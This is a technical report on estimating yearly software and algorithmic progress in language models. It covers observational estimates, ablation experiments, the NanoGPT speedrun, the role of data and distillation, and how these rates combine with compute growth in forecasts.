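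### The estimates side by side

| Source | Stage | Models released | Yearly rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training | 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | Mostly pre-training | 2023–2025 | 6× | 1–50× (across three families) |
| Ho and colleagues, regression with date | Mostly pre-training | 2023–2025 | 20× | 7–40× (95%) |
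| Ho and colleagues, lines | Mostly pre-training | 2023–2025 | 10× | 2–400× (spread of the lines) |
| MIRI, lines | Mostly pre-training compute, but capability after post-training | 2023–2025 | 16× (median) or 57× (weighted) | 2–200× (80%, around the author's judgement of 20×) |
| Epoch AI, Ho's judgement | All training | No single dataset | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

Some of the intervals describe statistical error within one model, some only show how far apart several results were, and two are personal judgements. None of the statistical intervals accounts for the bias that Whitfill described.

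Ho's figure of 10× a year is his best guess in 2026 for progress across all of training, including post-training, which is the further training that turns a pre-trained model into an assistant or a reasoning model. He did not calculate it from a dataset, and he says it might change from day to day. He believes the rate is fast mainly because different approaches all suggest several-fold progress each year. He also compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b. Using the relationship between compute and exam scores among other GPT models, he gets a rate of 2× to 5× a year from this pair, well below his best guess.

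Ho finds a rate of 10× a year hard to reconcile with the designs of released models. At that rate, efficiency would have risen about a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet their designs aren't very different. Better data could account for much of such a gain. Researchers can test how much comes from the designs by retraining old ones under controlled conditions.

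*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives another, lower estimate from released models, putting progress at about 3.6× a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 2× to 37×. Tadepalli's more recent paper pools four sources and gets about 2.5×, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. Half of the weight in that figure goes to the falling amount of compute needed to run a model and half to older evidence about training, so the figure doesn't indicate a slowdown. One of the training sources also lowers the average because it counts only the gains that are the same at every scale. Tadepalli notes that published estimates differ by an order of magnitude.

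Policy documents cite different parts of this range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2× to 6× a year and attributes it to a 2024 study. Those figures match the interval for pre-training up to 2023, so they exclude newer models. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites 3× to 60×. The upper figure matches MIRI's weighted average, which more than doubled because of a single line. A regulator planning two years ahead would expect compute requirements to fall 36-fold at 6× a year and 3,600-fold at 60×.

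### Why the estimates differ

Part of the gap between 2.7× and 16× comes from post-training. *Algorithmic progress in language models* left it out, but the newer studies use benchmark scores that include its benefits. Few developers publish how much compute post-training takes, so those studies mostly divide the full improvement by the compute for pre-training alone. This overstates progress when post-training takes a large share of the compute.

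Reasoning models are the most important case. The Epoch AI essay cites an estimate that early ones improved scores on science and mathematics tests as much as a roughly tenfold increase in compute would. If a one-time gain of that size falls within a two-year window, it multiplies the measured yearly rate by √10, or about 3.2. A measured rate of 16× a year would be about 5× without it. The gain is real, but a forecaster shouldn't expect it to recur every two years. Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer a question, which training compute doesn't include.

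Leaving out the teacher's compute has a similar effect. DistilBERT, a small language model distilled from Google's BERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. On a graph of released models, this looks like an efficiency multiplier of 33. Including the teacher's training brings the total to 103% of BERT's compute. Training on an earlier model's output in this way can only reach capabilities that already exist, which is one reason catch-up progress can be faster than frontier progress.

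Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models from their main analysis, but developers often don't disclose whether a model is distilled. The essay suggests that even OpenAI's o3, a frontier model when it came out, may have learned partly from GPT-4.5. Including the known distilled models lowered the estimate only from 6× to about 5×. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't measure the effect of undisclosed distillation.

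Developers also train models for the benchmarks that researchers use to measure progress. To check for this effect, Ho and colleagues compared capability scores from benchmarks that leading laboratories had reported with scores from benchmarks that none of them had. Models scored an average of 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At k = 0.168, it corresponds to about twice the compute, which would be a modest distortion over several years of progress. But the test can't detect training that improves models' performance on exam-style questions in general more than it improves their real work.

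### Closed models without compute figures

None of the datasets behind these estimates includes models from 2026. Extending the datasets is difficult because developers of closed models rarely publish training compute, and neither method can use a model without an estimate of its compute, even if researchers can measure its capability well.

If a closed model in the invented example at the start had also reached the chosen level in January 2024, using 1.5×10²⁴ FLOP, replacing A with that model would lower the rate from 10× to 3.75× a year. If the closed model had instead come out in January 2025 and used 10²³ FLOP, the true rate would be 40× a year. Models missing from the data can therefore bias the estimate either way, and data on open models cannot show the direction of the bias.

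Rough guesses of compute don't help the statistical method much. If outsiders know a model's compute only to within a factor of five, b is uncertain by 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 units. That is nearly a full year's rise in b, which Ho and colleagues found to be 0.297 units. Averaging over many models would reduce the error if the guesses were independent, but they often rest on the same assumptions about chips and training times.

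A forecaster could avoid the gap by assuming that frontier compute is still growing at 4.5× a year and applying the short formula to public benchmark scores, but the result would no longer be an independent measurement of software progress. If compute had actually grown by 9× a year, the same scores would imply software progress of 2.9× instead of 5.9×. A yearly rate for 2026 is therefore mostly an extrapolation from models released by the end of 2025, and the remaining data come increasingly from open models, which are often catching up with closed ones.

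## Checking the yearly rate by experiment

Researchers can also check the yearly rate by training old and new designs under the same conditions, measuring how much compute each invention saves, and seeing whether the combined savings match the trend. Gundlach and colleagues did this for 2012 to 2023. They tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain that *Algorithmic progress in language models* had calculated by compounding its yearly rate.

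### Removing inventions one at a time

The team started from a modern transformer with only 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with its older version. They compared how much compute each model needed to reach a loss of 5.3 on web text, the lowest loss all the models could reach. They tried several learning rates for each model, because an old component can look worse than it is with settings chosen for a new one.

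| Component | Older version | Newer version | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | After each layer | Before each layer | 1.87 |
| Optimizer, the rule that adjusts the weights | SGD | AdamW | 1.67 |
| Position encoding, which marks the order of the tokens | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44 |
| Activation function, applied inside each layer | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17 |
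| Learning-rate schedule | Square-root decay | Cosine decay | Under 1.05 |

None of these changes halves the compute, and because they overlap, their combined saving is smaller than the product of their individual savings. Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than 10× with their own experiments and less than another 10× with published estimates for inventions they had not tested. That leaves a factor of more than 220 unexplained.

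### A gain that grows with compute

The researchers then looked for inventions that save more in larger runs. They trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar sizes, and fitted a curve to the best results of each design:

**loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)**

C is the training compute, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α sets how quickly the rest of the loss falls as compute grows.

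| Design | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Transformer with older components | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, but the LSTM's is much lower, so the LSTM falls further behind as compute grows. Solving the equation for C gives the compute each model needs to reach a given loss. For a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needs about 8.5×10¹⁵ FLOP and the modern transformer about 1.2×10¹⁵, a multiplier of roughly 7. For a loss of 4.4, the LSTM needs about 8×10¹⁷ FLOP and the modern transformer about 3×10¹⁶, a multiplier of roughly 25.

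These figures differ slightly from the paper's because they use rounded exponents. The paper's first version, from November 2025, gave multipliers of 6.3 and 26, which the revised version changes to 7.9 and 29. Many summaries still quote the earlier multipliers as the gains at 10¹⁵ and 3×10¹⁶ FLOP, which are the amounts of compute that the transformer uses, not the LSTM.

Gundlach and colleagues found one other scale-dependent gain, from dividing compute differently between parameters and text. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended in 2020 that most of any extra compute should go into a larger model. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022 that the text should grow about as fast as the model, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from Hoffmann's formula for loss, without training new models, and got a multiplier of about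 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP and about 7 at 10²³.

### How growth in compute can look like invention

At equal loss for the LSTM and the modern transformer, the multiplier is proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute. Gundlach and colleagues assume that frontier compute grew 4.2× a year. At that pace, the multiplier grows by a factor of 4.2^0.28, or about 1.5, every year.

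Suppose a developer switches to the modern transformer once and afterwards changes nothing except the size of its training runs:

| Year | Compute budget (FLOP) | Multiplier over an LSTM | Multiplier over the same transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0×10¹⁷ | 14 | 1 |
| 1 | 4.2×10¹⁷ | 20 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.8×10¹⁸ | 30 | 1 |
| 3 | 7.4×10¹⁸ | 45 | 1 |

An analyst who uses the LSTM as the baseline records software progress of about 50% a year, even though nobody has invented anything since year 0, while one who uses the transformer records none. The 2012–2023 estimate assumes that the gain depends on the date, so it can attribute gains to new methods when they came from using an old method at a larger scale.

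A developer whose compute is growing still gets the gain, but it stops if compute stops growing. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, illustrates this with figures from the paper's first version. Relative to an LSTM, the total gain by 2025 was 21,400× at the growing compute frontier but only 155× with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency doubles about every 7 months at the frontier and about every 13 months with compute fixed. Most of the 155× comes from a single change, the switch to transformers. A forecast of a compute slowdown, or of automated research on a fixed stock of chips, should therefore not simply carry over the historical rate.

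### How firm is the total?

Gundlach and colleagues combined the measured gains with a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, in which only a few of many sub-networks process each token. The fitted curves approximately reproduce their revised total for a run of about 2×10²² FLOP. The gains are roughly 410× from the switch to the modern transformer, 4× from Chinchilla scaling and 2× from mixture-of-experts, which multiply to about 3,300×.

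| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain, 2012–2023 | 6,930× | 3,360× |
| Yearly rate | 2.23× | 2.1× |
| Shortfall against 22,000× | 3.2× | 6.5× |

In their abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference, Gundlach and colleagues still give the higher total and attribute close to 90% of it, on a logarithmic scale, to scale-dependent inventions.

The target of 22,000× is slightly off because the earlier study calculated it for 2014 to 2023. Compounding that study's central rate of 2.7× a year from 2012 gives about 56,000×, which makes the shortfall about 17-fold. The yearly rates are a fairer comparison, and 2.1× is within the earlier study's interval of 1.8× to 6.3×.

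Extrapolation is a bigger problem. Epoch AI's Anson Ho notes in his essay that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the researchers extended the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Even the multiplier at a loss of 4.4 appears to depend on the fitted line, since an LSTM would need about 8×10¹⁷ FLOP to reach that loss. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction. With the loss held at its measured value at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranges from 485× to 35,860×.

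The LSTM curve could also understate how well LSTMs scale. Researchers have spent years learning to train large transformers well, while few have tried to scale up LSTMs. In this study, just switching off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, cut the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. If further tuning gave LSTMs a steeper curve, the transformer's advantage at large scale would shrink.

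Including other omitted gains would raise the total. The researchers ran no experiments on data, and the total excludes better text, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and post-training. The factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts may also be too low, since Forethought cites one estimate of 7× at 10²² FLOP and another of 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP, both growing with compute.

The exact total is therefore very uncertain, and a close match with the observational trend would have been partly luck. The evidence for a growing gap between LSTMs and transformers is stronger, because the two curves already diverge within the range where the researchers trained both.

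### Many small gains: the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, offers a different kind of check. Participants train a small model to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text, as fast as they can on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The contest started from a version of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. Because the text, target and hardware stay fixed and every record comes with its code, outsiders can see what produced each gain.

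METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, reviewed the contest's history from May 2024 to March 2026. In that time, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Each record reduced the remaining time by only about 4% on average. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes from one stretch of the contest, each estimated to save between half a second and four seconds.

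METR also used an AI model to help classify the records by where each idea came from. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed 6.7×, adaptations of existing work 3.0×, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6×. Changes that METR rated as shallow or moderate, such as adopting a new library or tuning a setting, produced about 21× of the 31×.

The speedup compounds to about 6.5× a year, but this is a poor estimate of software progress in general. Much of it came from adding known techniques that the starting code lacked, so the weak baseline exaggerates the gain, as weak baselines also do for data filters. Training time also falls when the code uses the chips better, even if the FLOP count stays the same. METR cites two analyses that go back to the original 2019 GPT-2, and both found that FLOP efficiency improved by about 1.6× to 1.7× a year.

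The record history also leaves out failed attempts, and there can be many. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two AI agents worked on a version of the contest that counts training steps and allows changes mainly to the optimizer and its settings. After about 10,000 runs and 14,000 GPU-hours, their best result was 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990.

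Some of these gains may not carry over to larger models. Muon, an optimizer invented in the speedrun, did carry over, and developers later used it to train the far larger Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. But a learning rate tuned for a 90-second run may be useless in one that lasts months. The contest shows that small gains can compound into a large one at a fixed size, but not how many of them a frontier developer could use.

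### Did better data do most of the work?

The LSTM experiments and the speedrun both hold the training text fixed, so they can't measure gains from better data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that these gains are larger than those from algorithms. He compares Qwen3, a 2025 model from Alibaba, with Meta's Llama 2 of 2023. He writes that their designs and training set-ups are almost identical but that Qwen3 is vastly better, which he attributes to its larger and more closely targeted training data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions.

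Millidge also points to spending on data written or checked by people. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply it to developers, each had revenue of around $1 billion. He admits that he offers no detailed evidence, and the Qwen3 example mixes the effects of data and compute, because training on a larger dataset takes more compute. To separate them, he proposed training model designs from 2022 and 2025 on data from both years, with the same compute.

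*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports an experiment close to this. The team took one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Loss is hard to compare across text collections, so they used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, changing from the 2019 text to the 2025 text improved the score as much as using 12.0 times the compute would have, and changing the recipe improved it as much as using 3.7 times the compute.

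The two factors multiply to 44×, but the team measured a gain of 1.57× a year from changing both, which compounds to only about 15× over six years. The team still considers the two kinds of improvement mostly independent, because adding one effect for the text and one for the recipe explains 88% of the variation in scores. That result concerns scores at a fixed amount of compute and doesn't guarantee that the two compute factors can be multiplied, so a forecaster should use the 15×.

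The measured data gain also depends on the benchmarks. Models trained on The Pile, which includes scientific papers, legal opinions and code, scored much worse than those trained on OpenWebText, the 2019 collection of web pages. The team suggests that little of this specialised material helps with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. Coding tests could well have ranked the collections differently. The recipes also got only limited tuning, so the uncertainty in the 3.7× figure is larger than its statistical error.

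The recipes could matter more, relative to the data, in larger runs. The team notes that a small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, while some design changes matter mainly because they keep very large runs stable. According to Forethought, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that filtering helps when compute is limited, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter.

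The amount of compute at which filtering stops helping depends on the text. The Apple study's rule for Nemotron-CC implied that this point would come at about 4×10²⁵ FLOP. In another pool of web text, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* found that the best share to keep grew more slowly, as compute to the power 0.14 instead of 0.25. If that trend held, filtering would stop helping at about 10³⁰ FLOP.

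Ho thinks that data and scale-dependent inventions both matter, but he isn't convinced that either fully explains the fast rates in observational studies. In the Epoch AI essay, he notes that capabilities have recently risen without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than a gain that depends on growing compute does.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) estimates that better learning algorithms, excluding the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, have probably brought a gain of less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year. He thinks the eight-month halving time comes mostly from the scale effect. As a check, he breaks down the fall in the cost of matching GPT-2, from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73 with nanochat, a later project with public code. He guesses that cheaper hardware contributed 6×, learning algorithms 5×, more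 efficient use of the hardware 2.5× and better data 8×, which multiply to 600×.

Only the learning algorithms and the data reduce the compute needed. Together they reduce it by 40×, or about 1.7× a year over seven years. This agrees with the other small-scale results, but Byrnes chose the factors to fit the known total and says he is not an expert on training language models.

| Evidence | Period | Result held fixed | Yearly rate |
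|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated to the frontier | 2012–2023 | Loss | 2.1× |
| NanoGPT speedrun, measured from the original GPT-2 | 2019–2026 | Loss | 1.6–1.7× |
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, up to 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2019–2025 | Ten benchmarks | 1.57× |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, from published results | 2012–2023 | Loss | 2.7× |

These experiments give lower rates than the 6× to 16× estimated from recent released models, but they don't refute those estimates. All three experiments leave out post-training and the proprietary data that leading developers buy, and two cover only small models. Their results still make it hard to attribute a rate of 10× a year to new designs alone. The dispute over data is partly about measurement, because targeted text can greatly raise exam scores while barely changing the loss on ordinary web pages.

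### What one measured multiplier says about other sizes

Google's 28% saving comes from a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with about 9×10²¹ FLOP. Suppose that ordinary training follows the modern transformer's curve, with an exponent of 0.093, and that SALT's multiplier at this size really is 1.38. The multiplier at a thousand times the compute then depends on SALT's own exponent:

| Exponent with SALT | Multiplier at 9×10²¹ FLOP | Multiplier at 9×10²⁴ FLOP |
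|---|---|---|
| 0.088 | 1.38 | 0.93 |
| 0.093 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| 0.098 | 1.38 | 1.96 |

A change of 0.005 in the exponent can turn the saving into a loss or raise it from 28% to 49%. The exponents for the older and modern transformers differ by 0.004, which Gundlach and colleagues call minimal. Google's experiment used a single training size, which gives no information about the exponent, so it can't show which row is right.

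To measure how the saving changes with scale, researchers would have to train with and without the small teacher at several compute budgets, preferably spanning at least two orders of magnitude, and tune both versions at each budget. They would also have to decide whether the teacher grows with the student. Lu and Liu kept the teacher at 0.7 billion parameters, and its effect on in-domain perplexity got worse as the student grew, which suggests that a fixed teacher becomes less useful. Until someone measures the trend for SALT itself, 1.38 is an estimate for benchmark scores at around 10²² FLOP, and forecasts for much larger runs should use a range from below 1 to above 1.38.

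## Separating cheaper copies from progress at the frontier

A method that makes the largest training runs more efficient can produce a capability that no model has had before, while copying an existing model into a smaller one only makes its abilities cheaper. Forecasters therefore need a separate rate of software progress for each kind of saving.

### Catch-up and frontier progress

Suppose a developer first reaches some capability with 10²⁵ FLOP, and a year later another developer reaches it with 10²⁴. Catch-up progress on that capability was 10× that year. Frontier progress is a rise in the highest capability any model has reached, and a forecaster wants to know how much of it comes from software and how much from larger training runs.

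According to MIRI's post on the subject, catch-up progress is easier to measure than frontier progress because researchers can calculate it from released models. The frontier rate depends on what the old methods would have achieved in a much larger training run that nobody carried out, so researchers have to train smaller models with those methods and extrapolate.

Distillation from a larger model can affect the two rates very differently. Suppose a developer's best model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and distilling it into an equally good student takes 2×10²⁴. Counting only the student's compute gives an efficiency multiplier of 5. If that multiplier came from an ordinary improvement, a new run of 10²⁵ FLOP would have an effective compute of 5×10²⁵ and should produce a better model than any before it. Distillation can't produce that model, because no teacher of that quality exists yet. Anson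 Ho makes the same point in a note to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

Competitors can also catch up quickly without copying outputs, because once one company succeeds, the others know that the goal is achievable and often have some idea how to reach it.

A model that takes less compute to train isn't always cheaper to use. MIRI compared two Alibaba models released about 7.5 months apart. The later one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, scored higher than Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute. But it cost more to run, because the price per token was similar and its answers used many more tokens.

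### DistilBERT with its teacher included

The standard example is DistilBERT, a small copy of BERT that Hugging Face released in 2019. Epoch AI repeats the claim that DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of the training compute, but the 3% figure is doubtful.

*DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) reports the 97% but not the 3%. Training the student took eight Nvidia V100 chips about 90 hours, or about 720 chip-hours. For comparison, the paper mentions that RoBERTa, a more heavily trained relative of BERT, took 1,024 V100s for a day, or 24,576 chip-hours. The 3% may come from the ratio of these two figures, which is 2.9%, but the student's teacher was BERT, not RoBERTa.

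A better comparison uses BERT itself on the same type of chip. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) cites an Nvidia report of training a BERT model on 64 V100s in 79.2 hours. If this was BERT-base, the version that DistilBERT copied, the sum becomes:

| What the forecaster counts | V100-hours per model | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained in the ordinary way | 5,069 | 1 |
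| DistilBERT, with the teacher free | 720 | 7.0 |
| DistilBERT plus its teacher | 5,789 | 0.88 |
| Ten such students sharing one teacher | 1,227 | 4.1 |

Training the student takes about 14% as much computing as training BERT, not 3%, so the first copy takes 14% more computing than BERT alone. Later copies can still save a lot. This is consistent with Busbridge and colleagues' finding that distillation is worthwhile when a teacher already exists or will be used to train many students.

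These figures are in chip-hours, and a comparison in FLOP would be less reliable. Sanh and colleagues don't say how many steps they trained for, and even the compute used to train the teacher, BERT-base, is uncertain. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) estimates it at 1.64×10²⁰ FLOP, assuming 250 billion training tokens. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a million steps of 128,000 tokens, or 128 billion in total, but adds that 90% of the steps used sequences a quarter as long. If each step had the same number of sequences, the total was only about 43 billion tokens.

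The 97% figure also overstates how close DistilBERT came to BERT. On GLUE, a set of nine language tests, DistilBERT averaged 77.0 and BERT 79.5. A baseline built on ELMo, an older model, averaged 68.7, which is 86% of BERT's score. DistilBERT kept about 77% of BERT's lead over that baseline.

The student also got some of the results of BERT's training directly, as weights, rather than by learning from soft labels. Sanh and colleagues started it with every second layer of the trained BERT network. When they used random starting weights instead, its average GLUE score fell by 3.7 points, more than when they removed the loss on the teacher's soft labels.

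### What developers have disclosed

Distillation has become common in released models. Meta distilled the small and mid-sized Llama 4 models of 2025 from a larger one called Behemoth, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. It distilled one of them, Maverick, while Behemoth was still in training. Microsoft trained phi-4, from the end of 2024, partly on text generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Generating phi-4's synthetic data took about 25% of its pre-training compute budget, an unusually high share.

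DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, gives a clearer view of the costs. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from R1 to train smaller models, including several from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the examples at about 4 billion tokens in total. For a student of 7 billion parameters, one pass over them takes

**6 × 7×10⁹ × 4×10⁹ = 1.7×10²⁰ FLOP**

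Training R1 took an estimated 4×10²⁴ FLOP, about 24,000 times as much. The total should also include the student's earlier pre-training, but a forecaster who counted only the student's compute would leave out R1's.

The copies also perform unevenly across tests. The table below gives scores on AIME, a mathematics competition; MATH, a set of competition-style problems; and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. R1 has more parameters than the table shows, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token.

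| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter copy reaches 95% of R1's score on MATH but only 69% of its score on GPQA. Ho calculates that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed for a given score by several orders of magnitude on MATH, but only several-fold on GPQA. He tentatively estimates a several-fold saving for broad capabilities. One of his examples is Olmo 3, an open model that beat others of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. He treats that sixfold saving as an upper bound on distillation's contribution, since the developers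 changed other things too.

Evidence about the leading closed models is mostly indirect. Ho infers from the speed of OpenAI's "mini" models that they have several times fewer parameters than the models he believes they copy. Anthropic has accused its competitors DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges, perhaps 100 billion tokens.

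Better accounting would help make this distinction. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes that developers count all of a project's compute, except what went into existing open resources, and report it item by item. The total would then include the compute used to train a private teacher built for the project, but not an existing, openly released one. According to Epoch AI, regulators typically count only the student's training run.

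### Does copying bring a gain every year?

There was a dispute about this in the comments on Steven Byrnes's post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Byrnes cites an estimate that the compute needed to run a model of a given quality falls by about 3× a year. He attributes most of this fall to distillation, because the small models that copy the largest models improve as the largest models do.

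A commenter objected that distillation gives only a one-time gain. Small models improve suddenly when developers first adopt it. After that, unless the method itself improves, each new generation of Google's small Gemini Flash models should improve on the last by roughly as much as each new generation of the larger Pro models does.

Byrnes replied with an example in which Alice distils an older Claude Opus model into 100 billion parameters and Bob distils a newer, better one into 40 billion. Bob's copy loses more of its teacher's ability but starts from a better teacher, so the two copies may score the same. If teachers keep improving, the compute needed to run a model at that score keeps falling even though the method of distillation hasn't changed. The commenter accepted that copies of a fixed size would improve, but counted this largely as progress in data.

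They describe different quantities, and the same problem arises when a forecaster measures training compute. We can separate the two using the figures behind Ho and colleagues' main estimate. Better methods add about 0.30 units of capability a year, and growth in frontier compute of 4.5× a year adds about 0.25. We can compare two small models whose own training compute never changes. One learns without a teacher, while the other copies the best large model and always stays the same distance behind it.

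| Small model | Yearly gain from methods | Yearly gain from the teacher's larger runs | Apparent software progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 0.30 | 0 | 6× |
| Copies the frontier | 0.30 | 0.25 | 26× |

The difference is a factor of about 4.5, which is the growth in the teacher's compute. An analyst who counts only the student's compute records that growth as software progress. The commenter is right that adopting distillation gives the small model only one jump relative to its teacher. Copying does keep reducing the cost of a fixed capability, as Byrnes says, but this part of the gain lasts only while the teachers keep improving.

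The 26× figure is an illustration, and probably too high for a student of fixed size. Smaller R1 copies fall further behind their teacher than larger ones do, so such a student would probably fall further behind as its teachers grow.

### Fast estimates without known copies

Ho and colleagues get a slightly higher estimate of progress when they leave out the known distilled models. If copying explained most of the measured progress, leaving them out should have lowered the estimate. Epoch AI also notes that some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress.

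This is evidence that software progress is more than copying, though undisclosed distillation weakens that evidence. The main method also tracks the most capable models of their time, which had few better models to learn from, so we should expect distillation to matter less for this method than in a comparison of the models that reached a fixed score with the least compute.

MIRI's author considers it unprincipled to exclude distilled models from a catch-up estimate, because developers will normally use existing models to train new ones. That is a good argument when estimating catch-up, but the exclusion makes sense at the frontier, where a forecaster wants to know what a developer can achieve with no better model to copy.

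### Where a small teacher fits

Training with a small teacher doesn't require a stronger model to exist first. The student is meant to become better than its teacher, so the method could in principle advance the frontier by helping train the world's most capable model, even though it uses the same kind of soft labels as DistilBERT.

The measured gain is modest, however. Google's multiplier of 1.38 on benchmark scores equals about two months of software progress at 6× a year (ln 1.38 / ln 6 = 0.18 years), and the multiplier of about 1.04 on loss equals about eight days. Both multipliers leave out the compute used to train the teacher, and nobody has shown that either holds at frontier scale.

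The commenter's objection that the gain happens only once also applies more strongly here. A student that copies a stronger model benefits when someone trains an even stronger one. But a developer who adopts a small teacher and gets the same factor of 1.38 in every generation raises efficiency once, without changing its yearly growth.

### Which rate answers which question

Forecasters can use a catch-up rate to estimate when others will be able to afford today's capability, and a frontier rate to estimate when a new capability will first appear.

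| Question | Rate to use |
|---|---|
| When can a developer with much less compute match today's best model? | Catch-up, including distillation |
| When can it do so without access to stronger models or their outputs? | Catch-up, excluding distillation |
| How long will a legal compute threshold cover models as capable as today's? | Catch-up |
| When will any model first reach a capability that none has now? | Frontier |

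Suppose a capability first appears in a model that took 5×10²⁵ FLOP, and another developer can afford only 10²⁴. The requirement has to fall 50-fold, which takes

**ln 50 / ln 16 = 1.4 years**

at a catch-up rate of 16× a year, or 2.2 years at 6×. The second row of the table matters because access isn't guaranteed. MIRI mentions a report that Anthropic cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude, and Ho points out that leading companies could keep their strongest models to themselves or a few selected customers.

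Catch-up forecasts are fairly easy to test. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index after an estimated 3.8×10²⁴ FLOP of training. In December 2025, a MIRI author predicted that by 29 September 2026 a model would reach 65 with about 1.9×10²³ FLOP, a 20-fold reduction. A critic who had called his method unreliable predicted 3×10²³ FLOP, about a 13-fold reduction. Checking either forecast requires a compute estimate for the model that reached 65 with the least training compute, and its score on the same version of the index.

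## Putting the gains into a forecast beside compute growth

To forecast the frontier, a forecaster has to combine software progress with the growth of the training runs themselves. Both raise effective compute, so their yearly rates multiply:

**growth in effective compute = growth in training compute × software progress**

Epoch AI estimates in its *Trends in AI* dashboard (updated November 2026) that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. Two other figures on the dashboard are consistent with this rate. Training costs rise 3.5× a year, and a dollar buys 1.49× as much chip performance each year, which multiply to 5.2× a year.

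For software progress, take 3× a year as a cautious rate and 10× as a fast one, both from studies of released models. Effective compute then grows 15× or 50× a year. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, which makes it possible to say how much of the growth comes from compute:

**ln 5 / ln 15 = 59%, or ln 5 / ln 50 = 41%**

### From effective compute to a capability measure

Most forecasts are about what models can do, so growth in effective compute has to be converted into growth in capability. On the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built from 38 benchmarks, capability rises by 0.168 times the logarithm of effective compute. Growth of 15× a year should add 0.46 units a year, and growth of 50× should add 0.66. The frontier actually rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A software rate of 5.3× reproduces 0.55 exactly. Ho and colleagues' own estimate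 is 6×, but they derived it from the same scores, so it doesn't independently confirm the rate. The conversion can still help catch mistakes. If a forecaster's growth rates for compute and software together imply 1.5 units a year, at least one of them is wrong.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same method with different units. According to Epoch AI, the top score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

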